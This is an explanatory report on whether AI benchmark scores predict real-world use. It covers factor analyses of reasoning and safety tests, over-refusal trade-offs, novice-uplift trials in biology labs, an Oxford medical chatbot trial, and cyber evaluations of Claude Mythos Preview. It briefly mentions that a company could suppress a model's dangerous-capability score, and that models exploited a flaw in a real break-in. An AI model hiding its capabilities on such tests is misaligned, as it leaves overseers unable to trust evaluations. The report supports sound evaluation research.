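A later analysis supports this with a different method. *BenchMIRT* (2026), from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), used item response theory with several abilities instead of one. It covered 100 open models and more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks, six for reasoning and ten from a safety suite. Without information about what each benchmark was supposed to measure, the method found two main dimensions, which Ai2 identified as general reasoning and safety. WMDP, again with inverted scores, had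 a correlation of −0.89 with general reasoning and no significant correlation with safety. BBQ, a test of social bias that developers often list under safety, also correlated mainly with general reasoning (0.85).

Even with a correlation of 0.89, the typical prediction error is about 46% of the standard deviation of the scores being predicted (√(1 − 0.89²) ≈ 0.46). If WMDP scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, predictions based on general reasoning scores would typically be off by about 7 points.

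There are also reasons to expect a weaker relationship among today's leading models. Ren and colleagues' sample ranged from a model with half a billion parameters to some of the largest open models of early 2024. Such wide ranges raise correlations, as in the virology example, and clues in the answer options of WMDP and many general tests may have raised them further. All of Ai2's models came out by March 2025, and neither study included a test of troubleshooting or hands-on work.

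### The evidence for several dimensions

Tests of how models behave fit a single factor much less well than tests of what they know. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, whose shortened safety tests appeared earlier, also examined what their eight benchmarks have in common. Among the 134 models with complete data, one factor explained 47% of the variation, two explained 69% and three explained 77%. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues named the three after the tests that reflect them most strongly:

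- **Refusal strictness** is how readily a model declines requests.
- **Truthfulness** was almost unrelated to refusal strictness, with a correlation of 0.01.
- **Contextual harm** had a correlation of 0.65 with refusal strictness, but followed a different pattern across the tests.

Two of the benchmarks, HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, reward refusing harmful requests, and models' scores on them were highly correlated (0.89). A third, OR-Bench-Hard, rewards answering harmless requests that look harmful. Scores on it correlated negatively with scores on the other two (−0.67 to −0.77), so models that did better at refusing harmful requests usually did worse at answering these harmless ones.

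A plain average of these three tests can rise when a model gets worse. Suppose a model scores 70% on each, and its developer then makes it refuse more requests of every kind. It now scores 85% on both refusal tests and 50% on harmless requests. The average rises from 70% to 73%, although the model refuses half of the harmless requests. If the two refusal tests, which are near duplicates, counted as one, the average would fall to 67.5%. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues advise testers to ask, before adding a benchmark to an average, whether the average already includes a test of the same ability and whether a higher score means the same thing as on the other tests.

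Results on the ECI's capability tests also vary along more than one dimension when humans are included. Most people solve nearly all of the ARC-AGI puzzles but score near chance on GPQA, while many models do the opposite, and no single scale can represent both patterns. A 2026 extension of the ECI therefore gives each test-taker four scores and includes groups of humans ranging from average adults to committees of experts.

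| Axis | Tests that define it |
|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | Abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | WMDP biology and chemistry, GPQA, FrontierMath |
| Agentic capabilities | Long tasks in software and remote work |
| Legacy question answering | Older exams that are mostly saturated |

WMDP falls on the same axis as ordinary science and mathematics tests, which is consistent with the results of Ren and colleagues and Ai2. On this axis, the leading models of August 2026 scored higher than every human group. The best model scored 81% on WMDP's chemistry questions, against 43% for specialists. This gap reflects breadth of recall more than the ability to do science, because the questions cover a whole field and no specialist knows all of it. On the agentic axis, the same models were only about level with skilled generalists. Averaging the two axes would hide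 the difference between knowing a subject and carrying out long tasks.

The four axes are less certain than the table suggests. Only 6% of the possible pairs of test-taker and benchmark have a score. Repeated runs of the calculation produced different axes until its makers added assumptions, for example that a specialist is at least as good as a skilled generalist at everything. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently.

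The number of factors depends on the tests, the models and the rule for when to stop adding factors. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), an early analysis of HELM scores from 29 models found three factors, which were comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. Zhu cites another study that found eight, while the standard rule in Zhu's own analysis kept one. Ai2 found safety and reasoning dimensions in a collection of safety and reasoning tests, and concedes that a different collection could produce others. A virology factor could hardly appear in data with only one virology test, even if virology is a distinct skill.

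A single factor can summarize scores well and still miss something useful. Four of Zhu's benchmarks imitate paid professional work. A simple average of the other benchmarks explained 77% of the variation in scores on these four, and three factors explained 81%. This is a small improvement, and under some prediction methods the simple average did better.

### What an average assumes

Factor analysis describes how models differ from one another, not how good any of them is. Suppose three models score 70%, 80% and 90% on a written test and 7%, 8% and 9% on a test of planning an experiment. The scores are perfectly correlated, so one factor explains all the variation in them, yet all three models are bad at planning. A strong general factor therefore doesn't show that a capable model has every skill a task needs.

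Averaging also hides weaknesses, because a high score in one subskill can offset a low score in another. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) argues that this is unacceptable when the intended use has a bottleneck. In legal work, for example, a high score on quantitative questions does not make up for citing a source that nobody can find.

Suppose a task has five steps, all of which must succeed. Model X has a 0.9 chance of success on four steps and 0.1 on the fifth, and model Y has a 0.7 chance on each. If success on one step does not affect the chance of success on the others (the independence assumption), each model's chance of completing the task is the product of its five chances.

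| Way of combining the steps | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| Geometric mean | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| Harmonic mean | 0.35 | 0.70 |
| Weakest step | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| Product (chance of completing the task) | 0.07 | 0.17 |

X has the higher mean, but Y is more than twice as likely to finish. The first four rows come from one family of formulas, which *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) uses to control how far strengths can offset weaknesses:

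combined score = ((x₁ᵖ + x₂ᵖ + … + xₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p).

With *p* = 1, the formula gives the ordinary mean. As *p* falls, low scores count for more. The formula approaches the geometric mean as *p* approaches 0, gives the harmonic mean at −1, and approaches the weakest score as *p* approaches negative infinity. The weakest score is a poor measure of progress because it does not change until the weakest skill improves.

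Independence is a strong assumption, because some projects may be hard at every step and others easy throughout. If so, Y's chance of finishing could be well above 0.17, up to 0.70. X's could never exceed 0.10, because a chain of required steps can't be more reliable than its weakest step. The calculation also has to use the chance of completing each step in practice, and a score of 90% on written questions about a step doesn't imply a 90% chance of completing it.

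The comparison changes again if a person or tool can take over the weak step. If someone with a 0.9 chance of success does X's fifth step, X's chance of finishing rises to 0.9⁵, or 0.59. The same help with one of Y's steps raises Y's chance only to 0.22. X is therefore far more useful to someone who has the missing skill, even though Y is more likely to finish alone. In a sensitive domain, X could be the more worrying model if its weak step is handling laboratory equipment and the user is a trained technician.

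A single number can hide uneven evidence about different skills. In cybersecurity, for example, an attacker has to find a weakness in software and then develop a way to exploit it. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of them about exploiting weaknesses. It placed Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months, but this estimate mainly reflects skill at exploitation. There was no comparable benchmark for finding weaknesses on which the best models still had room to improve. Companies using the model reported finding many more weaknesses, but they had also started spending much more on the search, so it was unclear how much better the model was at finding them.

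### When a general index is enough

A general index is an adequate first screen when models differ widely and the aim is only to choose which to examine more closely. An institute with 50 new open models and time to test ten could reasonably start with those with the highest ECI. Since predictions from the index can be several points off, the institute should also include models slightly below its cutoff.

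The screen fails for models with unusual training. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may have a low ECI despite being very capable in its own field. The index can also overstate a model's hazardous knowledge, as it might for the models that O'Brien and colleagues trained without hazardous texts.

Comparing two leading models also requires a domain profile, a set of separate scores for the skills that matter in one field. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* takes a step toward this by re-estimating a model's capability from the benchmarks in one field, using each benchmark's difficulty and slope from the general index. A model with a mathematics score of 160 and a general score of 155 does as well on mathematics tests as a typical model with a general score of 160. The method needs at least two benchmarks in the field. For cybersecurity, Epoch AI had to add 34 benchmarks because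 the general index contained almost none.

Epoch AI scales these domain scores to all rise at the same overall pace, so they cannot show whether one field is advancing faster than another. Each score is also an average within its field, so it can hide a weak step just as a general index can. For the five-step task, a tester would do better to report all five scores and say which steps the likely user could do without the model.

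## How biology test scores compare with what novices achieve

Scores for individual steps of a task measure what the model can do, but not how well a person can use it. When OpenAI's o3 outscored most virologists on VCT in 2025, it was still unclear, as METR (2026) recalls, whether such a model could help a novice do laboratory work that they could not do alone. Two experiments published in February 2026 addressed this question, one with written and computer tasks and the other in a laboratory.

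### What makes a score a good proxy

A benchmark score is a good proxy for real use if it predicts what people achieve with the model. The direct way to check is to give similar groups of people models with different scores, leave another group without a model, and set everyone the same practical task. The table shows two invented outcomes of such an experiment.

| Group | Model's benchmark score | Success if the test is a good proxy | Success if it is a poor one |
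|---|---|---|---|
| No model | – | 8% | 8% |
| Model A | 40% | 10% | 14% |
| Model B | 50% | 15% | 15% |
| Model C | 60% | 20% | 13% |

In the third column, success rises by five points for every ten points on the benchmark, so a tester could make a reasonable forecast for a new model that scores 55%. In the last column, all three models help, but their benchmark scores don't show which helps most. Showing that models help people therefore doesn't establish that a test measures how much they help.

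Researchers can also compare participants with one another, checking whether those who do well on written questions with a model's help are more likely to succeed later in the laboratory. This would show whether the two kinds of task require the same skills.

Neither experiment compared models in this way. Participants in both could switch freely among several leading models, so nobody can match a single model's score with a group's results. The experiments can show whether a set of models with expert-level scores makes a large difference to novices, as many readers of those scores assume it does.

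### Written and computer tasks

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices questions and tasks from eight benchmarks. Most of the team worked at Scale AI or SecureBio, and SecureBio had developed several of the tests. Ten participants, with backgrounds such as English, film and psychology, took six static benchmarks. They alternated between tasks with models and tasks with the internet alone, and had up to 90 minutes for a single VCT question. Another 47 participants, who had a technical background and could program, worked on two agentic benchmarks. Most of them did one task, with or without models, and the time limit for the longest task was 13 hours.

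The paper reports that novices' accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17% with models, roughly a 3.4-fold increase. Its summary describes novices with models as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio. An accuracy of 5% gives odds of 0.053 (0.05 / 0.95). Multiplying by 4.16 gives odds of 0.219, or an accuracy of 18%, which fits the reported rise. If the starting accuracy is exactly 5%, the odds ratio's 95% interval of 2.63 to 6.87 corresponds to an accuracy between about 12% and 27% for novices with models.

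The low starting point is partly due to how the tests were made. On VCT, novices with only the internet scored 5.1%, no better than guessing at random on each statement in the shortest questions. SecureBio had filtered out the questions that a web search could answer, so these novices were bound to do badly, and this low baseline inflates the ratio.

The table compares novices who had models with the models alone and with human experts.

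| Benchmark | Novices with models | Models alone | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 27.7% | 43.8% (o3, whole test) | 22.2% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 41.3% | 41.1% (average) | 31.0% |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 25.3% | 49.2% | 32.5% |
| LAB-Bench | 42.2% | 60.5% | – |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 27.8% | 21.1% (best) | – |

On three of these five tests, the novices would have scored higher by copying a good model's answers. Zhang and colleagues found that people who deferred more to the models tended to score higher. Most participants (83%) tried to verify what the models told them, but someone who doesn't know the subject can easily replace a right answer with a wrong one. Novices with models were also overconfident, scoring about 45% when they were 100% confident. Refusals probably explain little of the shortfall, since about 90% of participants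 with models gave no sign of trouble with the safeguards.

The shortfall also varied from test to test. Models alone did better on the molecular biology test than on the pathogen test, while novices using models did much worse on it. A model's own score therefore did not reliably predict how well novices using it would do, even on the same kind of written question.

On Humanity's Last Exam, novices using models beat the best model. Zhang and colleagues suggest that going back and forth with a model helps especially on open-ended questions. The evidence is thin, because the study used only 18 of the exam's questions, each answered by one participant. Five correct answers out of 18 would give 27.8%, with a margin of error of about 21 points. A few participants also found the exam's questions online, and the team stopped collecting data on the exam early.

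Models made no clear difference on a long virology design task, where novices scored 53% with them and 58% without. Everyone received the key research paper, so the task was mainly about understanding it. Models may help less once a novice has the right source, but this was a single task with about 15 participants, and part of the instructions was missing.

The static results also come from a small sample of ten people, and most questions had only two participants. Alternating the conditions accounts for differences in ability between people, but participants could use what they learned from a model in one task on the next task without one. They also knew which condition they were in, and those on the written tasks received an hourly wage with no bonus for correct answers, so some may have given up sooner on hard questions when they had no model.

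A large gain is still likely, because the difference was large and appeared on seven of the eight benchmarks. But the outcome in this study was a test score, so a novice could complete a task by pasting the question into a chatbot and getting a correct reply. In a laboratory, the novice would still have to carry out the work after getting that reply.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) reports a trial by the non-profit Active Site. Earlier hands-on studies had been short or had at most about ten participants. Active Site recruited 153 adults with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience and randomly assigned 76 to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The team chose these models for their high scores on VCT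 and parts of LAB-Bench.

The participants worked alone on five tasks over 39 four-hour sessions. Three core tasks represented the main stages of making a virus from a known genetic sequence, but they used harmless materials and were not linked in a way that would produce anything dangerous. Each participant received a goal but no instructions, and had to choose supplies from a list that included irrelevant ones. The models ran with their safety classifiers off. Staff assessed the results without knowing which group each sample came from.

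| Task | Internet alone | With models | Ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes | 78% | 82% | 1.05 | 0.89–1.25 |
| Growing cells (core) | 55% | 69% | 1.25 | 0.97–1.62 |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 18% | 16% | 0.85 | 0.42–1.69 |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 12% | 18% | 1.54 | 0.72–3.29 |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% | 1.58 | 0.57–4.43 |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 | 0.24–2.62 |

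The last row shows the main outcome, which the team had specified in advance. Five people in the internet group completed all the core tasks, compared with four in the group with models. None of the differences in the table is statistically significant, although success was more common with models on four of the five tasks.

The models look more helpful when partial progress is counted. Hong and colleagues split four of the tasks into 22 steps and counted how many participants completed each one. The group with models was ahead on 21. That group also succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner, with fewer attempts. For each of the four tasks, the team estimated an 81% to 96% probability that models helped people get further.

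### Neither no effect nor a large one

The trial was too small to show that the models had no effect, because so few people finished. The team had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. If models doubled the odds of finishing, the success rate would rise from 6.6% to about 12%. The team calculated that a trial of this size would detect such an effect only 36% of the time.

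Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* explains that one or two lucky participants could change the main result. If two more people in the group with models had finished, that group's completion rate would have been 7.8%, compared with 6.6% for the other group, and readers might have drawn the opposite conclusion.

Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in one statistical model that allows for differences in task difficulty and participant skill. They assumed that the effect of AI on one task is informative about its effect on the others. For a typical task of this kind, they estimate that access to AI multiplies the chance of success by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, which ranges from reducing success by about a quarter to more than doubling it. The estimated probability of any gain is 85.5%.

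The same analysis makes a very large gain unlikely, but it doesn't rule out every gain that people would call large. For the three core tasks together, the estimated ratio is 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. Before the results were known, subject specialists and experienced forecasters predicted success rates of 12% without models and 27% with them, a 2.25-fold gain that falls just inside the interval. They clearly overestimated how many people would finish, but they may have been right about the ratio. The team chose this analysis after seeing the results, so it is weaker evidence than a test planned in advance.

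The 1.42-fold gain here is not directly comparable with the 3.4-fold gain in the written study. More than half of the internet group grew cells, so even perfect assistance could have raised success on that task only 1.8-fold. Scores on the written tests started near zero and had no such ceiling.

The trial also did not require participants to obtain supplies, set up a laboratory or combine the tasks into a single process, as a real project would, and they could not study the subject at home. All of them were novices, whereas SecureBio considers people who already have some of the skills a more likely threat. SecureBio also warns that readers may take a result like this to mean "no risk" when the trial's design could not detect a risk.

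### Where one task went wrong

SecureBio and the research organisation RAND reviewed the trial's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks to find out why people had failed. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) describes the results for the DNA task. Before touching any equipment, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a collection and decide how to join them. Both choices can be made at a computer, so a language model should be able to help with them.

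In the original analysis, nearly everyone seemed to get past this stage: of the 60 people in the group with models who requested materials, 56 had asked for the correct pieces. Only 12 completed the task, so hands-on work looked like the main obstacle. But many of the 56 had also asked for incorrect pieces, so Rodriguez and colleagues checked the notebooks to see what each person used in their final attempt.

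| Stage of the DNA task | Participants with models |
|---|---|
| Assigned to the group | 77 |
| Requested materials | 60 |
| Used the right pieces | 33 |
| Also used a suitable method | 29 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

Only 29 people had a plan that could have worked, and 12 of them (41%) succeeded. The original count implied a 21% success rate at the hands-on stage. More people failed because their plan was unworkable (31) than failed with a workable plan (17).

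The 41% may be too high for the whole group, since people who chose a good plan may also have been more careful in the laboratory. If it did apply to all 60 people who requested materials, correct plans for all of them would have led to about 25 successes instead of 12. That would be 32% of the group, compared with the 18% who succeeded with the internet alone. Better planning advice could have turned a slight deficit into a clear lead on this task. This calculation is a best case, and it does not cover the other two core tasks.

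Rodriguez and colleagues also compared models from mid-2025 with models from 2026. The older models made several consequential mistakes that the newer ones no longer make, and handled poorly written questions much less well. The researchers conclude that a new trial could find a larger benefit. This is reasonable, but comparing advice can't show whether novices would follow the better advice or succeed with it. The 17 people who failed despite having a workable plan were already past the stage where that advice would have helped most.

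### Weighing the explanations

Four explanations are possible for the modest laboratory result: the novices lacked tacit skill, the models gave wrong advice, the novices asked poor questions, and the models were too old. These can all be partly true, because they concern different stages of the work.

Some evidence supports tacit skill as an explanation. Participants in both groups most often named YouTube as helpful, ahead of any single model, which suggests that some techniques are easier to learn by watching than by reading. Yet 55% of the internet group learned to grow cells, which depends on sterile technique and on judging the cells by eye, skills people traditionally learn from a mentor. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, draw on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience to argue that inexperience is a weaker safeguard than many assume.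 The trial's results on growing cells support their argument. The results on producing a virus are less clear, because at least four in five participants in each group failed and the success rates alone don't show why.

There is more direct evidence of wrong advice, at least in the DNA task. Joe Torres, a senior researcher on the trial, said in the Hindustan Times article *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". The trial data fit this description. Participants with models submitted their first requests for materials sooner than the internet group, but requested the correct materials at a similar rate. They also lost confidence in the models between the second week and the eighth, while the internet group became more convinced that models would have helped them.

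This is a problem for the benchmarks, because the team had picked these models partly for their scores on questions about the same kind of work. But in the trial, unlike in a benchmark, participants had to decide which files and details to give the model and whether its reply made sense. A text-based test could still detect this failure if its questions were more like those novices ask.

The quality of the participants' questions is harder to assess. Total use ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens per person, and 40% of the group never uploaded a photograph, although a photograph can contain details that a beginner fails to describe. Heavier users were not clearly more successful at growing cells. The estimated odds ratio was 1.39, with an interval from 0.71 to 2.73, so a useful benefit remains possible. The team could run this check only on growing cells, where participants had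 less trouble getting good instructions than with DNA. Everyone had received four hours of training in using language models, so a lack of basic instruction is unlikely to be the whole problem.

The gain was larger on paper than in the laboratory, likely because novices started the written tasks with a complete question and finished once they had answered it. The age of the models cannot explain the difference, because both experiments used models from mid-2025, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. Newer models are available, so both experiments may understate what novices can do today. GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, scored 61% on VCT, more than twice what the novices scored with 2025 models.

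For the DNA task, then, wrong advice is the best-supported explanation, and poor questions probably made it worse. Newer models should reduce both problems. It is still uncertain how much a lack of tacit skill would then hold novices back, because too few people in the trial reached the hands-on stage with a sound plan.

### Looking for correlates of uplift

Since large trials cannot keep up with new models, SecureBio proposes looking for "correlates of uplift", meaning test results that track how much a model helps people in practice. The name comes from the term "correlate of protection" in vaccine research, which means an easily measured quantity, such as the level of an antibody in the blood, that researchers use to estimate how well a vaccine protects people.

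The search would start with a trial that records in detail how people used the models. Researchers would look for the points where a model helped someone past an obstacle or led them into a mistake, and match each one with benchmark questions about the same skill, writing new questions where none existed. They would then check whether differences in the models' scores on those questions matched differences in what people achieved with each model. If so, a tester could run the questions on a new model, even before its release, and estimate its effect on novices at a small fraction of a trial's cost.

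Suppose novices in a baking trial keep ruining their bread because a model tells them to add the salt directly to the yeast. The researchers could turn the novices' question into a test item, keeping its vague wording. If newer models avoid the mistake and their users bake better bread, scores on the item may correlate with novice success. If the bread is no better, something other than the advice was holding the novices back.

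The SecureBio and RAND reanalysis covers the first part of this process. It identifies a specific mistake, shows how many people's plans failed at that stage, and finds that newer models do better. It does not include results from people using the newer models.

That part needs a lot of data. The trial would have to assign each participant to one model, with models of clearly different ability, instead of letting everyone switch between them. Researchers would need the full conversations, notes on what people did next, and results for each step as well as for the whole task. They would also need about 110 people per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in success from 16% with one model to 32% with another. Five models would take about 550 people, more than three times as many as Active Site recruited.

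Even then, the researchers would have only five pairs of scores and success rates. With five points, a correlation must be above about 0.88 to be statistically significant by the usual standard. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest a minimum R² of 0.25 for a useful stand-in, which corresponds to a correlation of only 0.5. Counting steps instead of completed tasks would provide more information from each participant, but it would not add models. Results from several trials would help if the trials used the same tasks and shared at least one model.

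Comparing individual conversations would provide many more data points, but they would be harder to interpret. If people who received correct advice succeeded more often, that could be because the advice helped or because more capable people asked better questions. Assigning the models at random makes it easier to separate these explanations.

A test that predicts novices' success could also stop doing so as models improve. Once every model gives the right plan, questions about planning will no longer distinguish them, and success will depend on something else, such as how well a model can spot a problem in a photograph. Usefulness may also jump suddenly as test scores improve. If a task has five independent steps and a person's chance of success on each rises from 50% to 90%, the chance of completing the task rises from 3% to 59%. A straight line fitted to the early results would miss most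 of that increase.

Developers would also have a reason to influence the test. SecureBio points out that a company could suppress a model's score on a dangerous-capability test while the model's underlying ability kept growing. Researchers would therefore need to check a correlate found in past trials against new trials from time to time. According to SecureBio, Active Site plans further trials that will cover other threats and address some of the problems in the first trial.

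## How test scores compare with use in medicine, cybersecurity and ordinary work

A medical trial at Oxford, published as a preprint in 2025 and in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026, gave each participant a single model, unlike the biology trials. It also checked whether results on exam questions and with simulated patients predicted how real people would do.

### The Oxford trial

For *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues recruited 1,298 adults in the UK. Each imagined having the symptoms in one or two of ten written scenarios, such as a sudden, very severe headache at the cinema. Participants chose one of five levels of care, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they had in mind. Three doctors had agreed on the right level of care for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

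The team randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups used a chatbot running on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or the National Health Service website. Each group gave 600 answers. The team also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
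| Model names one in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant names one in the final answer | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% |
| Model alone chooses the right level of care | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant chooses the right level of care | Under 44.2% | Under 44.2% | Under 44.2% |

People with a chatbot were no better than the control group at choosing the level of care, and they were worse at naming relevant conditions. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high (95% interval 1.45 to 2.13). At that ratio, if a third of the chatbot users named a relevant condition, about 47% of the control group did.

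The first three rows of the table show two separate losses. In one, relevant suggestions became about 26 percentage points less common when the model had to get the facts from a person. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 began with only part of the necessary information, and the user added more symptoms later in only 7 of those. Two people described almost the same headache to GPT-4o, but only one mentioned that it had come on suddenly. GPT-4o advised that person to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

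The second loss, of at least 34 points, came after the model had made a correct suggestion. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these were right. Participants listed an average of 1.33, and 38.7% of these were right, which is only slightly better than picking from the model's suggestions at random.

Some of the gap between models and people may come from the scoring, which counted an answer as correct if any listed condition was relevant. This favours long lists, and most participants named only one or two conditions. The scoring rule can't explain why the control group did better, since it applied to them too.

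### Exam questions and simulated patients

Bean and colleagues selected 236 MedQA questions that mentioned the conditions in their scenarios. For each model and scenario, they compared the model's score on these questions with the results of the people who had used it. The model's score was higher in all 30 comparisons for naming conditions and in 26 of 30 for choosing the level of care. In several cases, a model scored above 80% while its users scored below 20%. The two sets of results were largely uncorrelated.

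That lack of correlation is weaker evidence than it sounds. Some scenarios had very few matching questions (only six for tinnitus), so a single answer could move the exam score by 17 points, and noise like that can hide a real relationship. The 30 comparisons also come from ten scenarios and only three models, so they mainly test whether exam scores predict which complaints the models handle well. Three models are too few to show whether a model with a better exam score is more useful to patients, which is what a health service choosing between models would want to know.

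Simulated patients are a cheaper substitute for a human trial. The team had GPT-4o play a patient with no medical knowledge, consult one of the three models and answer the same two questions. The simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of conversations and chose the right level of care in 57.3%, both well above the rates for real participants. Their answers also varied far too little. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, they chose the right level of care in all ten attempts or in none.

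On scenarios where simulated patients did 10 points better at choosing the level of care, real GPT-4o users did only about 3.3 points better (±2.5). For naming conditions, the estimated relationship was close to zero for GPT-4o and Command R+ and slightly negative for Llama 3. The margins are wide because each estimate uses only ten scenarios, so a moderate relationship is still possible. A developer relying on the simulation would still have expected most users to name a relevant condition, and most did not.

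### Newer medical models

The trial ran from August to October 2024 and used models that are now old. Its participants were healthy volunteers paid £2.25 to play patients, and they may have tried less hard than someone in pain. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks but consider it unclear whether their users would do better too.

According to *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026), the best reasoning models now match or beat physicians on demanding diagnostic tasks, but almost all the evidence comes from curated cases, in which someone has already collected the relevant facts and written them down. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls the gap between a patient's first words and such a case the "preformulation gap". Doctors close it by asking questions. In a 1975 study of 80 new outpatients, the diagnosis doctors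 made from the referral letter and the patient's history matched the final diagnosis for 66 of them.

The same paper tests models chosen to approximate ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, with and without a short instruction about guiding a patient towards care. It checks whether a model asks the key questions first, corrects unsafe plans, judges urgency sensibly when facts are missing and leaves a summary that a clinician can use. This is much closer than an exam to testing what went wrong in many of the Oxford conversations. But better questions from the model address only the first loss, and the second accounted for more than half of the total drop.

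Even people with medical training have trouble using a model's advice. In an earlier study that Bean and colleagues cite, physicians with a language model were only marginally better at diagnosis than physicians without one, and both groups did worse than the model alone.

### Security exams and hands-on tasks

The user can matter much less in cybersecurity, because a model can work on software directly. CSIS gives this as one reason AI threats have become real sooner in cybersecurity than in other fields.

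There is little direct evidence on whether written security exams predict practical results. Epoch AI's June 2026 review of Claude Mythos Preview, an attempt to gather all the public evidence on the model's security skills, uses no knowledge exam such as CyberMetric or the cybersecurity part of WMDP. The closest of its roughly fifteen benchmarks to a written exam tests whether models can turn plain instructions into computer commands. The case for the exams is therefore indirect: WMDP's cybersecurity scores closely track general capability, and more capable models have done better on practical tasks. The exams may be good enough to separate a weak model from a strong one, but not to compare two leading models.

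Even practical tests can give very different results for the same model. Mythos Preview scored close to the maximum on Cybench, a set of 40 self-contained security puzzles, and on CyberGym, which uses known flaws in real software. But it succeeded in only 29.2% of attempts on CyScenarioBench, where a model has to carry out a simulated operation from start to finish. Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded in 16.6% and Gemini 3 Pro in none. If short practical tasks predict performance on long ones this poorly, written questions are unlikely to do better, because they are further removed from the work.

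The UK government's AI Security Institute found a similar difference between short and long tasks. Its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports continued improvement on self-contained challenges and significant improvement on multi-step simulations. Mythos Preview completed the "Cooling Tower" simulation in 3 of 10 attempts, and no other model completed it. But Quinn reported for the technology site Digit that the institute could not determine whether the model could attack well-defended systems.

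### A measured gain and a practical one

Epoch AI's review estimated that GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead of the trend in exploiting known flaws, and that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead. Some commentators had seen no such difference, partly because they were looking at results from an early version of Mythos Preview that performed about as well as GPT-5.5. Many of the first tests were also nearly saturated, so the gap became clear only on harder ones.

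The practical gain in finding flaws is much less certain. Across 21 organisations, the number of serious flaws on public record was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April 2026 and 262% above it, or 3.6 times as high, in May. But Anthropic was also offering up to $100 million in credits to organisations that used the model to search their software. If the number of flaws found rises in proportion to spending, organisations that spent 3.6 times as much would have got the May result with no improvement in the model.

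Two cases suggest that earlier models could already find many of these flaws. The security company AISLE reported that some small open models could recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic had presented as Mythos Preview's discoveries. The maintainers of curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, had reportedly already used several AI tools on their code, and Mythos Preview found only one more low-severity flaw and raised four false alarms. Neither case is conclusive. AISLE's test was easier than a real search if its models were told where to look, and new flaws are unusually hard to find in curl.

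Epoch AI concludes that the model's main advantages in this work are probably that it raises fewer false alarms and better identifies which flaws are serious. A simple count of flaws found would measure neither. Suppose one tool raises 100 alarms and another raises 25, and each set includes the same 20 real flaws. If checking an alarm takes two hours, users would spend 10 hours per real flaw with the first tool and 2.5 with the second. A small team might be able to keep up only with the second.

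Real incidents provide another kind of evidence. According to CSIS, OpenAI's models used a previously unknown flaw and moved between systems in the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. This shows that models could do this to at least one company outside a simulation, but it doesn't give a success rate, because nobody knows how many similar attempts would fail. The incident also shows a practical benefit for defenders, since Hugging Face used AI to reconstruct more than 17,000 logged events in hours instead of days.

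### What people ask models to do

A test can also predict real use poorly because it asks about the wrong things. *LLM Benchmark-User Need Misalignment for Climate Change* (2026) compared the questions in climate benchmarks with questions people had asked chatbots and questions they had asked other people on Reddit. The benchmarks concentrated on science and looking up facts. Users asked about a broader range of subjects and more often wanted knowledge they could apply, with a structured explanation. Their questions to chatbots closely resembled those to other people, so the mismatch with the benchmarks probably doesn't come only from how people use chatbots.

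A benchmark's name may not reveal such gaps. In *BenchBrowser*, Diddee, Yauney and colleagues (2026) point out that a "poetry" benchmark may contain no haiku. They built a search tool that finds the items relevant to a particular use across more than 20 collections of benchmarks. The tool also helps users check whether different sets of items for the same ability rank models in the same order. A hospital could search this way for questions about drug interactions before trusting a general medical score.

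Published usage data help show what a medical benchmark should cover. *CARE-Bench* (2026), a test of advice on when to seek care, cites a poll that found 32% of US adults had used AI chatbots for health information in the previous year. It also cites a study of more than 500,000 health conversations with Microsoft's Copilot, nearly one in five of which were about personal symptoms or conditions. A benchmark made only of licensing questions would leave out the uncertain, half-described complaints in many of these conversations.

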